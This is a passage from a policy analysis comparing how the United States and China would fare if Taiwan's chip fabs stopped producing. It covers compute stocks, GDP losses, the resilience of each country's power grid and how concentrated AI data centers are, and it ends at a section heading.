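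If unification were peaceful, staff and suppliers might stay, and the fabs could keep running under a government that decides who gets the chips. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a report on a tabletop exercise, finds that the United States generally has no good response to either peaceful or contested unification, because nobody has built enough capacity elsewhere. Washington could extend its export controls to the island, but that would hurt its own chip supply too.

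The table applies rough guesses about length to a program that grows 2.5 times a year and gets all its new chips from Taiwan.

| Event | Length of the halt | What ends it | American compute lost by the end of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs quarantine that holds all AI chips | 3 months | A decision in Beijing | 20% |
| Full blockade, fabs intact | 6 months, with the restart | Someone lifts or breaks the blockade | 37% |
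| War that leaves most fabs standing | 1 year, with repairs | A ceasefire, and the return of staff and suppliers | 60% |
| Destruction of the fabs | 3 years or more | New fabs, in Taiwan or elsewhere | 94% |

The last figure is an upper limit. If plants outside Taiwan supplied a tenth of the chips American companies would otherwise have bought, the loss after three years would be 84%.

Blockade and destruction differ even more in their long-term effects. If the fabs return to their planned output after a six-month blockade, the 37% loss shrinks to 9% within another year and a half. If the fabs are destroyed, the loss keeps growing for years. An attacker would have to destroy the fabs to set American AI back permanently, but would do better to leave them standing if it wanted concessions.

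### 2026 without Taiwan

Suppose Taiwan had made no chips in 2026, the best-documented recent year for both countries. The United States began the year with about 15 million H100e and, at a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, would end it with about 37.5 million. Without Taiwan's chips, it would still have about 15 million, nearly 60% less.

China began the year with about 3 million H100e, of which it rented about 1 million abroad. It then added roughly 1.1 million from its own designers, 100,000 from legal imports and perhaps 480,000 from smuggling, for a total of 4.7 million. The imported and smuggled chips are nearly all Nvidia's, which TSMC makes. Without them China would have 4.1 million, or 12% fewer.

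Large legal imports would have made China's loss bigger. If Beijing had let in all the million H200s that Washington approved, China would have ended 2026 with 5.6 million H100e, and a halt in Taiwan would have removed 1.5 million of these, or 26%. The loss would have more than doubled but still been less than half of the American one. To lose as large a share as the United States, China would have needed about 6.2 million H100e of Taiwan-made chips that year, four times as many as in this generous case.

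China would end the halted year with 4.1 million H100e whether its imports would otherwise have been large or small, because the halt would remove all of them. Larger planned imports would only increase how much compute it lost. The halt would also leave the United States with 3.6 times as much compute as China at the end of 2026, down from about eight times with normal production, or 6.7 times if China had imported heavily.

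These figures assume that Chinese chip production continues as usual, which is optimistic because Huawei uses Taiwanese and Korean parts. Bloomberg Economics assumes that in a war, Chinese manufacturers would face a 30% shortfall in chips of all kinds. The United States would presumably also order its cloud companies to drop their Chinese customers. The table adds these losses one at a time.

| What China loses for a year | Loss without large legal imports | Loss with a million H200s |
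|---|---|---|
| New imported and smuggled chips | 12% | 26% |
| The same, and 30% of its own chip output | 19% | 32% |
| The same, and all rented compute | 41% | 51% |
| All new chips from any source, and all rented compute | 58% | 64% |

China loses as much as the United States only in the last row, where everything fails at once. Even then, more than a quarter of China's loss comes from an American order unrelated to Taiwan's fabs. China's slower growth accounts for part of the difference between the two countries.

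The column without large imports fits 2026 better, and probably 2027 too. In May 2026 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Forkast. The research firm TrendForce had projected that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. That share would put China's loss between the two columns. Bernstein Research projects that China's AI chip capacity will exceed its demand by 2028, according to Forkast. That is hard to reconcile with the memory shortage, unless "demand" means what Chinese companies will be able to afford or install.

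American policy could still change which side would lose more. Rhodium Group describes US chip controls in December 2026 as at a crossroads between deal-making with China and strict enforcement, and expects something in between. If Taiwan stopped making chips now, the 600,000 or so H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong would replace all the imported and smuggled chips China would lose in the first year, if Beijing let them in.

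### How long China would need to catch up

If Taiwan's fabs were permanently lost, American compute would stay near its level on the day of the attack while China kept adding chips. How soon China caught up would depend mostly on how many chips it could make. Epoch AI projects that Huawei might make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or 12 to 18 million in the optimistic case for 2030.

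The latest year-end chip stocks, for 2025, are about 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in the United States and 2 million in China. Projected to the end of 2026, they are about 37.5 million and 3.7 million. These figures exclude rented compute because the United States would probably cut off China's access to it.

| Stocks when production stops | Gap | Time to close it at 1 million a year | At 12 million a year | At 18 million a year |
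|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 13 million | 13 years | 13 months | 9 months |
| End of 2026 | 34 million | 34 years | 2.8 years | 1.9 years |

At a million chips a year, China could not catch up before the chips became useless. If 10% of chips on both sides failed every year and the United States got no replacements, China would draw level after 14 years, mainly because most of the American chips would have failed. At 12 to 18 million a year, China would catch up in about one and a half to three years, with or without failures. The same attack could therefore preserve a large American lead for a decade or more, or put China ahead within a few years, depending almost entirely on how much memory China produces.

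But China cannot reach the higher rate soon. Suppose the halt began at the end of 2026 and Huawei made 1 million H100e in each of the next two years, 4 million in 2029 and 15 million a year from 2030. China would match the American stock in late 2031, nearly five years after the halt. That would give American companies time to get packaging plants running in Arizona, where TSMC's first fab could supply logic for up to about 13 million H100e a year. If China stayed at the lower rate, any American output above a million a year would keep it from ever catching up, and an output of 13 million would roughly match China's higher rate.

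The date of the halt matters as much as China's production rate. If American compute kept growing 2.5 times a year until the end of 2029, it would reach nearly 600 million H100e, and China would need more than 30 years to match it even at 18 million a year. If American compute only doubled each year, it would reach 300 million, and China would still need 16 to 24 years. The optimistic case for China therefore endangers the United States mainly if Taiwan stops making chips in the next year or two. The weaker real-world performance of Huawei's chips would lengthen all these times.

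If Taiwan stopped making chips, keeping Korean memory out of China would matter more to the American lead than it does today, and Korean companies would have much more reason to resist the restrictions. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM in 2026, but Nvidia could use very little of it without logic dies from Taiwan. Samsung and SK Hynix would have enormous amounts of memory and no legal customer for most of it. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make about 11 million H100e in 2028 if it could get ten times as much foreign HBM as Chinese suppliers provide that year. It considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion, but it assumes a normal market in which Nvidia outbids everyone. SMIC would also have to supply over 90,000 advanced wafers a month, which is more than even the high estimates of its capacity in 2027.

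### The two economies

AI chips are a small part of the chip trade. Phones, cars, washing machines and industrial equipment all need chips, and China makes more of these goods than any other country. Comparing whole economies therefore gives quite a different result from comparing AI programs.

Researchers can measure an economy's dependence on chips with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. If chips make up 20% of the cost of a brake controller and controllers make up 2% of the cost of a car, carmakers depend on chips for 0.4% of their costs by that route, and a researcher can add up all such routes. *Vulnerabilities in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, an OECD working paper, traces chip dependence this way. In *China is more exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions than the US* (October 2026), Epoch AI's Daniel Carey used the same kind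 of table to estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. Carey modeled both a shock in Taiwan and a decoupling, or severing of economic ties.

Input-output tables count what companies pay for chips, which can understate the harm from losing them. A carmaker can't sell a car that is missing a two-dollar chip, even if the chip is only 0.01% of the car's value. Bloomberg Economics therefore assumes that output in industries that use chips falls in line with chip supply. Its model then works in these steps.

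- Losing Taiwan removes 62% of the world's cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones. In a war, China also stops exporting its own chips.
- Industries that use chips directly cut output. In a blockade, this means 60% less advanced electronics and 30% less of goods such as cars. In a war, the cuts outside China are 75% and 65%.
- The input-output tables spread these losses to other industries, such as metal producers that supply carmakers.
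- The model adds lost trade and turmoil in financial markets. A war ends all trade between the United States and China, while a blockade brings tariffs of 50%.

Both scenarios last a year, and the war stays within Asia and the Pacific without nuclear weapons or strikes on either country's homeland.

| Loss of GDP in the first year | One-year blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 12.5% | 40% |
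| China | 8.9% | 11% |
| United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| World | 5.3% | 9.6% |

The war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. In the blockade, where the chip shortage causes most of the damage, China's loss is 2.8 times the American loss. This is very close to Carey's 2.7, but exposure and lost GDP are different measures, so the match could be a coincidence. In the war the ratio falls to 1.7, partly because China reserves its output of older chips for its own factories.

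The American figures could well be too low. Bloomberg Economics leaves out the loss of Chinese rare earths and magnets, and it warns that American stock prices and investment depend so heavily on AI that a crash could be worse than its model allows. The 62% share is also too low for AI chips, since Taiwan packages close to 100% of them. A 2022 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that American output would fall by 11% if Taiwan's chips stopped coming, according to TechSpot. The association represents chipmakers, who benefit when Washington worries about chips, but its forecast shows that estimates for the same event can differ by a factor of three.

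A blockade would also stop trade in more than chips. Rhodium Group, using 2021 data, estimated that about $565 billion of Taiwan's other trade would be at high risk.

China's economy depends on American AI as well. Its hardware exports have boomed in 2026 because American companies are building so many data centers, according to Bloomberg Economics research reported in *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports* (Hsiao, 2026). Bloomberg Economics concludes that slower American construction could hurt China economically more than it would help China strategically. If Taiwan stopped making chips, American data centers would have no chips and would need little Chinese hardware, even if the United States and China kept trading.

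A deep recession would not necessarily hurt China's AI program as badly as the rest of its economy. Domino Theory puts AI spending by China's four largest internet companies at about $70 billion a year, well under 1% of the country's GDP, and a government that could fund a war could cover that as well. The five largest American spenders were expected to invest about $600 billion in 2026, and much of that depends on investors' confidence. But even if investors stayed confident, these companies would have far less to spend the money on without chips from Taiwan.

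### Do export controls weaken Taiwan's protection?

Taiwan's chip industry may protect it from attack. The journalist Craig Addison called this a "silicon shield" in 2000, arguing that the United States, Japan and Europe would not let China cut off Taiwan's technology exports. The phrase now also refers to the idea that China will not attack because it needs the chips itself. Export controls mainly affect this second idea, because China has less to lose from the destruction of Taiwan's fabs if American rules already keep it from buying their best chips.

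Domino Theory argues that Taiwan's "silicon shield" probably began to weaken with the export controls of October 2022, and that moving production to Arizona weakens it further by making a disruption more tolerable for the United States. It also argues that the longer China stays short of compute, the stronger its incentive to use its hold over Taiwan before American AI gets too far ahead. Some Chinese commentators have openly linked Western restrictions to action against Taiwan. In May 2022 Chen Wenling, a former chief economist at a Chinese government think tank, said that Beijing should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions.

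Taiwan's leaders reply that the shield was never what protected the island. President Lai Ching-te points out that American support is older than the chip industry's dominance, and deputy foreign minister Chen Ming-chi cites geography and democracy as reasons Taiwan mattered before semiconductors. They have an obvious motive to say so while TSMC is building plants in Arizona under American pressure. Polls show that most Taiwanese believe moving production abroad weakens the shield.

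US export controls cover only a small part of what China gets from Taiwan. TSMC has made about 70% of the world's smartphone chipsets and 35% of automotive microcontrollers, according to Vision of Humanity, and Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo buy processors that come mostly from its fabs. A million H200s a year at $30,000 each would be worth $30 billion. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cut China's GDP by 11% in the first year, a loss of roughly $2 trillion. Even if the chips were worth five times their price to the Chinese economy, allowing their sale would raise the cost of war by less than a tenth, which is unlikely to deter Beijing if a $2 trillion loss doesn't.

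This reply is much weaker if Chinese leaders believe that AI will decide which country is stronger. They would then care more about the ratio of American to Chinese compute than about phones and cars, and a year's halt would shift that ratio in China's favor, from about 8:1 to 3.6:1. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026) proposes that Washington make the business case for Taiwan's stability to Beijing as well as at home, but that case would not be enough for leaders who think this way.

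Selling China more chips would not solve the problem either. Beijing kept most of the approved H200s out in 2026, so it was willing to have less at stake. Sales would have to reach about 6 million H100e a year for a halt to take as large a share of China's compute as of America's. At that level, China would have more than 10 million H100e at the end of the year, and the American lead in peacetime would be 3.6 to 1, the same as after a year without Taiwan's chips.

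## Which country's power supply could better absorb an attack?

China's power supply could probably absorb an attack better than America's. China builds far more generating capacity each year, makes most of its own grid equipment and uses a smaller share of its electricity for data centers. But most of its apparent surplus is wind and solar power that may not be available when demand peaks. Each gigawatt lost would also cut China's AI compute by a larger percentage than America's.

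### Slack in the American grid

A grid has to meet its highest demand of the year, so planners measure its spare capacity by the reserve margin, the amount by which dependable generating capacity exceeds peak demand.

Reserve margin = (dependable capacity − peak demand) / peak demand × 100%

A grid with 120 GW of dependable capacity and a 100 GW peak has a margin of 20%. If it loses 10 GW, the margin halves to 10%. If it loses 20 GW, a sixth of its capacity, it has nothing to spare at the peak, and any further loss means blackouts for some customers. In practice operators run short earlier, because the margin also has to cover ordinary breakdowns and unexpectedly bad heat waves. They have much more spare capacity when demand is low.

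Margins in the United States vary by region. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in the United States and Canada, found in its *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* that every region had enough capacity for a normal summer peak. New England's margin was 14%, just above its 13% target. The Northwest had 27%, but more than half of its generation is hydropower and the region was in a drought. S&P Global reported an expected margin of 36% in Texas for the previous winter.

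These margins have recently improved. The area NERC covers added 58 GW of capacity in a year, while forecast peak demand rose by 11 GW. Brooks (2026) argues in *Review of NERC’s 2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* that NERC is still too cautious, and that every region has at least 5% more reserves than its target after counting likely new projects and imports from neighboring regions. Counting imports is reasonable for a heat wave, but neighbors may have nothing to send if an attack affects them too.

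PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., has a more serious problem. Its July auction for capacity in the year starting in June 2028 fell 6.8 GW short of its requirement (PJM, 2026). That leaves a reserve margin of 14.7%, below the 20% target meant to limit shortages to one day in ten years. At 14.7%, PJM could lose about 13% of its dependable capacity before supply fell to the forecast peak. The auction brought in only 525 MW of new capacity. An analyst quoted by Utility Dive after the previous auction blamed slow construction on permits, financing and a shortage of gas turbines.

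Winter poses a different risk because many American power plants burn gas piped in as they need it. NERC's November assessment found the grid in better shape than a year earlier. In *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*, however, Walton (2026) reports that pipeline and transmission limits could still cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England in extreme weather.

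### How much of China's surplus is dependable

China had 4,010 GW of generating capacity at the end of May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts* (2026). Demand reached a record 1,518 GW on July 10, according to Xinhua's *China's power load hits record high* (2026). Together, these figures suggest a reserve margin of 164%, which would be extraordinary.

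But that calculation counts every solar panel as if it ran at full power at all hours. Even PJM, which has little wind and solar, has 202 GW installed in its territory but secured only 149 GW after adjusting for how plants perform when the grid is most strained. Wind and solar make up nearly half of China's capacity, so the adjustment there has to be much larger.

The table makes a rough comparison for a summer evening, using the end-2025 capacity figures in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). The availability percentages are assumptions.

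| Source | Installed (GW) | Available on a summer evening | Dependable (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, mostly coal | 1,500 | 85% | 1,275 |
| Hydropower, nuclear and other | 550 | 65% | 360 |
| Wind | 640 | 10% | 65 |
| Solar | 1,200 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 3,890 | | 1,700 |

A capacity of 1,700 GW is 12% above the July record. If the peak comes in the afternoon and solar runs at 15% of its rating, the margin is 24%. China's dependable surplus is therefore roughly 180 to 360 GW, a small part of the 2,400 GW by which its installed capacity exceeds its peak. Batteries, which these figures omit, would raise the range because they can move some solar power into the evening. China's percentage margin looks similar to that of many American regions.

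IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S* repeats a projection that China will have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030. That is slightly above the top of this range, so it's plausible if China keeps building coal plants faster than peak demand grows. The often-cited fact that Chinese coal plants run only about half the time is weaker evidence for such claims than it sounds, because a plant that sits idle in April may still run at full power on the hottest evening in July. Outside peak periods, though, idle coal plants are a useful backup, since they can keep weeks of fuel on site.

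China's dependable power capacity is also growing more slowly than its total capacity. China added 543 GW in 2025, of which 434 GW was wind and solar, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI Race* (2026). Thermal capacity grew by roughly 85 GW. The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that China's total electricity consumption will grow by 5.5% this year. If peak demand grew at the same rate, it would rise by about 85 GW, matching the added thermal capacity. But July's record peak was only 10 GW above the previous record, so the margin over peak demand may have widened in 2026.

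### Getting power to a data center

A power surplus somewhere in the country helps a data center only if the power can reach it. Electricity travels over high-voltage lines to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and then over local lines to the site. If any part of that route is full or broken, the data center has no grid power, even if power plants elsewhere are idle.

Even without an attack, Texas risked a local power shortage last summer. Its expected resources had risen by 12% and its forecast demand had fallen by 4.5%, so the state as a whole had plenty of power. But NERC warned that operators might have to cut off customers in the far west of the state, where demand had outgrown the power lines.

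China has a similar mismatch on a national scale. Much of its new wind and solar capacity is in the west, while most data centers are in and around eastern cities. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies told Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?* that these cities have trouble supplying enough power and have restricted new data centers. Zhitong Finance's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026) reports that China's electricity industry association expected tight summer supply in some regions.

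After a large regional loss of power, China could bring in much more electricity from far away than the United States could. China's west-to-east lines can carry more than 300 GW, about a fifth of its peak demand. The United States has three main grids, in the east, the west and Texas, and the ties between them can carry only about 2 GW. New American lines are mostly for reliability and for replacing old equipment, according to FERC (2026), the federal energy regulator.

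But Eco-Business' *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* reports that Hove considers a lack of flexibility the biggest bottleneck in China's grids. One sign is how much wind and solar power goes to waste. The government recently raised its limit on this waste from 5% to 10%, and the official figure is already just below the new limit, according to Asia Society's *China Energy Brief*. A grid that has trouble rerouting power on a windy day would presumably also have trouble rerouting it after an attack.

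| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Record peak demand | About 760 GW (July 2025) | 1,518 GW (July 2026) |
| Capacity added in a year | 58 GW, including Canada | 543 GW |
| Expected demand growth in 2026 | Nearly 2% | 5.5% |
| Data centers' share of electricity now | 4% to 5% | Under 2% |
| Data centers' share in 2030 | 9% to 17% | About 2% to 6% |

The American shares in the table come from *Powering Intelligence 2026*, a study by EPRI, the power industry's research institute. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues) projects that China's data centers will use 289 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 2.3% of the country's electricity. Wood Mackenzie forecasts 774 terawatt-hours, which would be about 6%. Even the higher share is below EPRI's lowest figure for the United States.

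This difference matters in an emergency, when a government can decide who gets the remaining power. If China lost a fifth of its electricity, its data centers would need about 2% of what was left. After the same loss, American data centers would need about 6% today and 11% to 21% in 2030. Keeping them running would then mean noticeably longer blackouts for homes and factories, which an elected government might be unwilling to defend.

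### Repairing and replacing equipment

Large transformers are among the slowest parts of a grid to replace. Manufacturers build them to order, and in 2025 American buyers often waited two to four years for one. American utilities import about 80% of the large power transformers they buy. Some come from South Korea, and a war in East Asia could delay those shipments. China is the world's largest maker of transformers and exports many of them. Utilities in both countries could use spares or move equipment from less important places to restore some supply long before replacements arrived.

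Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. By late 2025, they were taking orders for delivery around 2029 and 2030. An American utility that lost a gas plant would have to wait about that long for new turbines, unless the government gave its order priority. China also depends on foreign technology for the largest gas turbines, but gas provides only about 3% of its electricity, compared with about 40% in the United States. Chinese companies make the steam turbines for the country's coal plants.

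China normally adds 85 GW of thermal capacity a year, or about 10 GW every six weeks, which gives an idea of what its industry could do after an attack. It has a steady stream of nearly finished plants, along with the factories and crews to build more. It couldn't replace a destroyed plant in six weeks, though, because each one takes years to plan and build.

Ukraine provides the best evidence on how fast a country can repair a grid in wartime. Russia began its large-scale strikes on the power system in October 2022. On November 23, missiles blacked out much of the country and forced all the nuclear plants under Ukrainian control off the grid. Engineers reconnected the plants within about two days. Rolling blackouts continued through the winter, but in April 2023 Ukraine had enough power to resume the exports it had stopped six months earlier.

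Power plants took much longer to restore. Strikes in the spring of 2024 knocked out about 9 GW of Ukraine's generating capacity, equal to roughly half of the previous winter's peak demand. Ukraine had recovered only part of that capacity by the following winter.

Ukraine had some advantages that the United States and China would lack. It began the war with much more capacity than it needed, demand fell as people left and factories closed, and its European neighbors sent equipment and electricity. No neighbor could do the same for a grid 40 or 80 times as large. But the 9 GW that Ukraine lost in 2024 would be about 1% of peak demand in the United States and even less in China. Damage that nearly broke Ukraine's power system would be a local problem in either country, though a serious one for any data centers nearby.

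### Power at the data center itself

Many American developers are building their own gas plants, mainly because connecting a data center to the grid can take up to seven years, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*. Data centers worldwide had only 2 GW of on-site gas power running in March 2026 but planned about 114 GW more. Almost 90% of the projects were in the United States, as Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports.

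Cleanview expects about 3 GW, roughly 5% of American data center capacity, to be running by the end of 2026. Another 10 GW could follow in 2027 if every project with a signed tenant stays on schedule, but Cleanview doubts this will happen because permits are already causing delays. For now, nearly all American data centers depend on the grid.

On-site plants replace that dependence with others. They need a gas pipeline, and in a cold spell they compete with homes and power stations for gas. They also need turbines, which are scarce. A plant that serves a single data center has no other plants to back it up when a turbine fails, so its owner has to install spare units or accept more interruptions.

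Batteries respond instantly but usually run down within hours. They are good at covering the gap while generators start, and at smoothing the sharp swings in AI training's power use. They can also reduce the need for diesel, according to S&P Global.

Data centers typically store enough diesel to run their generators for a day or two, after which they need deliveries. A site drawing one gigawatt would burn about 1.7 million gallons a day, or nearly 200 tanker trucks' worth. Delivering that much is feasible for one site during a storm, but probably not for dozens of sites during a war, when hospitals and the military would also need diesel.

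Backup power can also cause trouble for the grid. According to NERC, data centers and other large users in the eastern United States once reacted to a disturbance by switching to their own generators at almost the same time. Demand fell by about 1,500 MW, which pushed up voltage and frequency. NERC has since told the industry to take essential actions on such large loads.

American grid operators also treat data centers as customers they can disconnect. In a shortage, they can ask the Department of Energy for emergency authority to move data centers onto backup generators as a last resort, according to *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026). PJM wants to connect new data centers faster if they agree to operate flexibly when the grid needs it. These rules make sense in peacetime and help keep the power on for everyone else. In a long emergency, they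 would make AI one of the first things to shut down, unless Washington changed which users lose power first.

### Why a blackout costs less than lost chips

Chips usually survive a power failure. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they lose only the work since the last copy and can resume when the power returns. Some equipment will fail on restarting, but developers will still have nearly all their compute.

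A blackout therefore reduces computing time, while a halt in chip deliveries reduces the stock of chips. The comparison below shows both effects over one year for a program that grows 2.5 times a year.

| Event | Computing work lost during the year | Compute missing at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| All data centers dark for the first month | 5% | None |
| All data centers dark for the last month | 12% | None, once power returns |
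| No new chips all year | 39% | 60% |

The program loses more work in the later blackout because it has more chips by then. It would lose as much work from a year without new chips as from having every data center dark for the first six months. Nothing in Ukraine's experience suggests that a country the size of the United States or China would suffer such a long, complete blackout. A short one could still matter if it came at a decisive moment in a race.

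A power shortage that lasted for years, however, would leave companies with new chips and nowhere to run them. The United States is more exposed to this because losing power would directly slow the growth of its AI program. Power supply is already the main constraint on building data centers there, and about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May, according to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026).

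China lacks chips more than it lacks places to put them. The 3.7 million H100e that it will have at home at the end of 2026 would need only about 8 GW, even if all of them used as much power as Huawei's. Selvaraju and colleagues count 32 GW of data centers in China at the end of 2025, and many stand idle, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. Chinese companies could move chips to a region that still had power, but many of the idle sites would need new cooling first, because AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

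### Compute lost per gigawatt

Two large data centers show how much less compute China gets from its electricity. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. SpaceXAI's main site has 1.11 million H100e on 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. That is about 480,000 H100e per gigawatt for Huawei and 1.18 million for SpaceXAI, roughly 2.5 times as many.

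The Huawei figure is uncertain. Cottier and Bye estimate the site's compute at 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.5. But SemiAnalysis also arrived at 2.5 by comparing Huawei's and Nvidia's specifications for complete systems, so 2.5 is a fair guess. The gap will probably widen. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the Blackwell chips at SpaceXAI's site.

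China therefore loses less than half as much compute as the United States for each gigawatt of power lost, but that loss is a larger share of its AI program.

| Effect of losing one gigawatt | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at home, end of 2026 | 37.5 million H100e | 3.7 million H100e |
| Compute lost | 1.18 million H100e | 480,000 H100e |
| Share of compute lost | 3% | 13% |

China would lose a larger share of its compute for each gigawatt lost because its AI program runs on about 8 GW, compared with about 32 GW for the United States at these efficiencies. The United States would have to lose 4 GW for every 1 GW China lost to lose the same share. If Huawei's chips were as efficient as Nvidia's, China's compute would need only about 3 GW, and losing 1 GW would shut down almost a third of it. The inefficiency therefore gives China some protection, but it also means China needs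 2.5 times as much replacement power to restore the same compute.

China's loss would depend on which chips lost power. Many chips in China are Nvidia's, and a gigawatt of smuggled Blackwells provides as much compute as a gigawatt of the same chips in Tennessee. If power were merely short and companies could choose, they would switch off their Ascends before their Nvidia chips.

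## Whose data centers are more exposed?

American data centers are much farther from Chinese forces than Chinese data centers are from American forces, but a somewhat larger share of America's compute is in a few very large campuses. If each country lost its five largest known AI campuses, the United States would lose about 13% of its domestic compute and China about 9%. China would still have more trouble continuing a large training run, because few of its remaining campuses are big enough to take it over.

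### How concentrated is the compute?

Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track 99 large AI data centers, most of them in the United States. Texas has 15 of them, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. In late November 2026 it had the computing power of 1.48 million Nvidia H100 chips, a third more than at the start of the month. The next four, which serve OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, each have the equivalent of between 770,000 and 1.02 million H100s.

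China's largest known campus, in Inner Mongolia, is much smaller. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that it has 123,000 H100e and suggests that ByteDance may be the user. The table compares the two countries, using Epoch AI's site estimates and the national totals projected earlier for the end of 2026.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at home | 37.5 million H100e | 3.7 million H100e |
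| Largest known campus | 1.48 million (4%) | 123,000 (3%) |
| Five largest known campuses | 4.85 million (13%) | 337,000 (9%) |
| Known campuses above 100,000 H100e | More than 20 | 1 |

The Chinese percentages are much less certain. If Epoch AI had missed one Chinese campus with 250,000 H100e, the share of the five largest would rise to 15%, above the American figure. Cottier and Bye searched China's main computing hubs and found only two campuses likely to match or slightly exceed the one they studied, so an omission that large is unlikely but possible.

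In both countries, most compute is outside the giant campuses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that the sites it tracks had 26% of the world's AI compute in March 2026. The rest was in smaller, older or undiscovered data centers.

The largest campuses have been growing faster than the world's total compute. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the world's compute doubles about every nine. The largest campuses may not keep growing faster than the total. Around June 2026, Epoch AI expected the largest campus at the start of 2028 to have 3.7 million H100e. At present growth rates, that would be 4% of American compute, the same as Colossus 2's share today.

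The five companies that held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 spread it over many sites, so any of them would lose only part of its compute if one campus were physically damaged. But a software fault or an intrusion could affect many of a company's sites at once.

Individual labs are also more exposed than the country as a whole. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown 2.5-fold since the end of 2025, as the world total has, OpenAI now uses about 4.4 million H100e and Anthropic about 3 million. The largest campus serving each lab would then provide about a quarter of its compute. Losing that campus would reduce US compute by 2% or 3% and could set the lab back by months.

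### China's move north and west

Since 2022 the Chinese government has pushed data centers out of the crowded east under a policy called "east data, west computing". It has designated eight national computing hubs, some near Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou and others in poorer inland regions such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou. Eastern sites handle work that needs fast responses, such as autonomous driving, while storage and model training move inland, where land, wind power and solar power are cheap.

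Developers are following the policy. More than half of China's planned data center projects are now in the north and northwest, according to BloombergNEF research in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). BloombergNEF expects that region to become the country's largest source of computing capacity by 2028. Damien Ma of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) that Beijing also wants data centers to absorb surplus renewable power. Ma's map shows the largest clusters concentrated in Inner Mongolia and neighboring Ningxia.

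Ulanqab, a city of fewer than 2 million people about 350 km northwest of Beijing, has grown fastest. Its data centers used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). That is an average of about 920 MW, close to what Colossus 2 could draw at the start of November. Much of that power must go to ordinary cloud servers, because all of Inner Mongolia has only about a fifth as much AI compute as Colossus 2.

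Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) puts Inner Mongolia's AI compute at 277,000 petaflops, or about 17% of the national total. At 16-bit precision, this is roughly 280,000 H100e. China Daily gives a slightly higher figure for May but a lower share, one-seventh. More than 90% of the region's compute is in a single official cluster with parks in Ulanqab and the regional capital, Hohhot. The move inland therefore gathers a good deal of Chinese compute in one region, where a long power shortage or a broken network link could affect many sites at once.

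Inner Mongolia plans to invest 731 billion yuan in computing, and projects already running account for only 7.5% of that. If compute rose in line with spending, the region would end up with about 3.7 million H100e, as much as all of China has at home now. Trivium China doesn't think the plan assumes access to Nvidia chips. Huawei might make a million H100e a year by 2028 with Chinese memory, and at that rate it would need more than three years of its entire output to fill the new halls.

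Elsewhere, China has many smaller centers, some built by local governments with little idea who would use them. By mid-2024, companies and officials had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers across all of China's regions, according to Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025). The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cited a state research center's finding that privately held servers used less than 5% of their processor capacity. That figure is two years old and covers ordinary processors, so it is weak evidence of how much AI chips are used today. Beijing still worries about waste, and large projects now need national approval before construction.

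China's data center industry is still scattered. SemiAnalysis examined 1,000 Chinese data centers and found more than 24 GW of capacity, of which ByteDance accounts for about a fifth, according to Baxtel, a data center directory. The average site has about 24 MW, or 2% of what Colossus 2's computing equipment can draw. Scattered sites are hard to destroy, but most of China's are too small or too poorly equipped to train a leading model.

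### How Epoch AI measured Horinger

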